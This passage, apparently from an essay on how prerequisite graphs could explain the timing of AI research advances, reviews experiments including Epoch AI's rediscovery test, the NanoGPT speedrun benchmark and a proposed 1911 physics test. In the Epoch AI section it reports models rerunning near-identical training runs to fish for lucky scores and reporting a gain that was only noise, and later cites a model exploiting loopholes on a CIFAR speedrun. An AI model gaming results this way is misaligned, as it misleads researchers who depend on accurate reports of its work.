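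However, "the base model" is too broad to be a single node. Qwen and Llama were the same size, and their results differed because of what they had learned from their training text. A graph that explains when reasoning models arrived needs separate nodes for scale and for text that shows people (or other models) checking and correcting their work.

### Asking a model to find an idea it hasn't seen

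Removing an idea from a system shows whether the system needs it, but not how long people would have taken to come up with it. Giving the problem to a solver that doesn't know the idea can provide some evidence about that. Epoch AI tried this in October 2026 with a method published that January (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

The method comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In ordinary reinforcement learning for programming, a model learns only whether its program passed, even though a failed program usually also produces an error message describing what went wrong. The new method gives the model feedback like this and has it recalculate how likely each piece of its answer is. Training then moves the predictions the model makes without the feedback towards those it made with it. The model in effect acts as its own teacher, and gets a correction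 for every piece of the answer instead of one score for the whole.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had finished training too early to know of the human method. Each got a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 GPU-hours, about 16 days on a machine with eight chips, but no internet access. Epoch AI then compared their results with the human method's, and also tried models that did know that method.

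| Model | Knew the human method? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 15% of the human method's gain |
| Claude Fable 5 | No | No improvement (the gain it reported came from random variation) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes, apparently from its training data | The highest score, but below the human method |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes, apparently from its training data | Tried the method and abandoned it |
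| Claude Fable 5, given the paper | Yes | Below the human method |

Sol's gain was 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training, and 35% without that adjustment. Even this gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had already learned. Both models also reran nearly identical training runs to get a lucky score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye had to remove such gains by hand, so anyone who repeats the test has to read the models' work as well as their scores.

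In the date rule, an advance's date is the date of its last prerequisite plus the advance's own duration, d. People had already found this method, so its prerequisites must have been in place. Epoch AI's test therefore measures only d, the time a particular solver needs once the prerequisites exist. For Sol and Fable 5, d was longer than 3,000 GPU-hours allowed, and it could be twice that long or a hundred times as long.

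Success would be stronger evidence about the graph than failure is. If a solver finds an idea using only what it was given, nothing else was necessary. Failure may be due to a missing prerequisite, too little time or a poor solver, and the score alone doesn't show which. The last three rows of the table suggest that these models lacked skill in carrying out research as well as ideas, since they fell short even when they knew the answer.

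*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, from July 2026, describes a similar test. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. Using unpublished work is a good way to make sure a model hasn't seen the answer, though each paper can be used only once.

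### Speed records for a small GPT

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, offers a longer series of steps. People compete to train a copy of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a fixed prediction error in the least time on one machine with eight H100 chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, they set 21 successive records and cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turns 19 of the steps into tasks for AI agents.

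In each task the agent gets the code of one record and tries to match the next. Its score is

(old record − agent's time) / (old record − next record)

If people cut the time from 10 minutes to 8 and an agent cuts it from 10 to 9.2, the agent scores 40%. Some agents got no help, while others got a hint about the idea behind the next record, given as pseudocode (an outline of the program), a description in words or a miniature paper.

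Without hints, no agent averaged more than 20%. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 16% to 26% with the description in words alone, 40% to 43% with pseudocode, and 46% with all three hints combined, its best set-up. If the idea had been the only thing missing, a full description should have brought the score close to 100%. For these models, more than half of the gain depended on turning a known idea into working code.

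In a prerequisite graph, an arrow from an idea to a milestone usually starts at the date the idea was published. But the published description may be of little use to others until somebody releases working code, and that release can then be the real prerequisite.

One record depended on a new tool, FlexAttention, which was released in August 2024 and is used to write fast custom versions of attention. The record followed in November, so in that form it could have come at most three months earlier. Zhao and colleagues suspected that their models had finished training too early to know the software, and gave them its documentation. The scores fell slightly, from 10% to 6% for o3-mini, so access to a prerequisite evidently doesn't guarantee the ability to use it.

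In another test, o3-mini built on its own code instead of starting each task from the human record. It recovered about 60% of the first improvement, 20% of the second and none of the third. When it started from the human code, it recovered 60% of the second improvement. Small faults in one step can thus make the next step harder, and a graph with one node per idea doesn't show this.

Those models are now old. METR (2026) reports that by April 2026 the contest credited four recent records to AI agents. The gains have been small, however. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* lists two AI contributions worth about 1.2% and 0.9%. Muon, a better way of adjusting a network's parameters that was invented by people, was worth 21%, equivalent to 16 to 20 contributions of the larger size. Muon has since been used to train much larger models, including Kimi K2.

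*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* compared Claude Fable 5 with two other models on a similar contest for image recognition. According to the title, Fable 5 ranked first both in speed and in exploiting loopholes in the task. Faster solvers make d shorter, but a record set through a loophole is not evidence about either term of the date rule.

METR also warns that ideas useful for the GPT-2 contest may already be in a model's training data. This risk grows with each new model because the old records and the discussion of them are public. If a newer model reproduces a 2024 record, it may have learned the method from its training data instead of working it out independently.

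Each record builds on the code before it, but many of the ideas could have gone in earlier or later, so the order of the records is not a prerequisite graph either. One could test for prerequisites directly by putting a late record's idea into an early record's code. If the idea works as well there, the records in between were not prerequisites for it. Because the training runs take minutes, this would be an unusually quick way to check the arrows of a prerequisite graph in a real line of research.

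### Physics as of 1911

The surest way to keep a model from repeating an idea from its training data is to train it only on text from before the idea existed. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of this kind for artificial general intelligence. The test would train an AI system on what people knew up to 1911 and check whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein reached in 1915.

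The choice of year determines which prerequisites the system starts with. By 1911 Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and had used it to predict that gravity bends light. The mathematics of curved spaces also existed, but Einstein took it up only in 1912, with Marcel Grossmann's help. A system that passed would show that the remaining step needed no new outside discovery, but it would have started with several of the hardest ideas.

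Repeating the test with different material could help show which earlier ideas the discovery needed. If a system succeeds with text up to 1911 but fails with text up to 1906, something published in between probably helped. Removing only the work on curved spaces would test whether that mathematics was necessary or whether a capable solver can reinvent it. Gandhi and colleagues made the same kind of removals, but from a training set instead of a library.

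The main practical obstacle is the shortage of text. In late 2025 researchers in Zurich announced Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion parameters. They trained the earliest version on 80 billion tokens of text from before 1913, while Llama 3 was trained on nearly 200 times as many tokens. If a model trained this way failed, too little training text would be a likelier reason than a missing idea in physics. A few modern prefaces or misdated books in the collection could also reveal the answer.

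### Why the order of a whole field stays open

None of these experiments can show the order in which a whole field would have made its advances, because even a complete and correct set of arrows allows many orders. For example, two separate chains of five ideas each can be finished in 252 different orders. The order a field follows depends on what people choose to work on, and the experiments remove that choice. Karpathy knew which later ideas had worked. Epoch AI told its models to look for a better training method, whereas a researcher in 2025 could have spent the same months on something else.

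The durations in an experiment don't apply to a whole field either. An agent with 3,000 GPU-hours starts with its computers ready and a clear goal. In a field, d includes the years when nobody tries, and it changes when a success elsewhere attracts money and people.

The closest we could come to rerunning history would be to start many separate groups of agents from the same early training script, let each group choose its own problems, and compare the orders in which the groups discover ideas. One idea would be a good candidate for a prerequisite of another only if it came first in every group. The speed records would suit this experiment, except that today's agents have already read about the order in which people set them.
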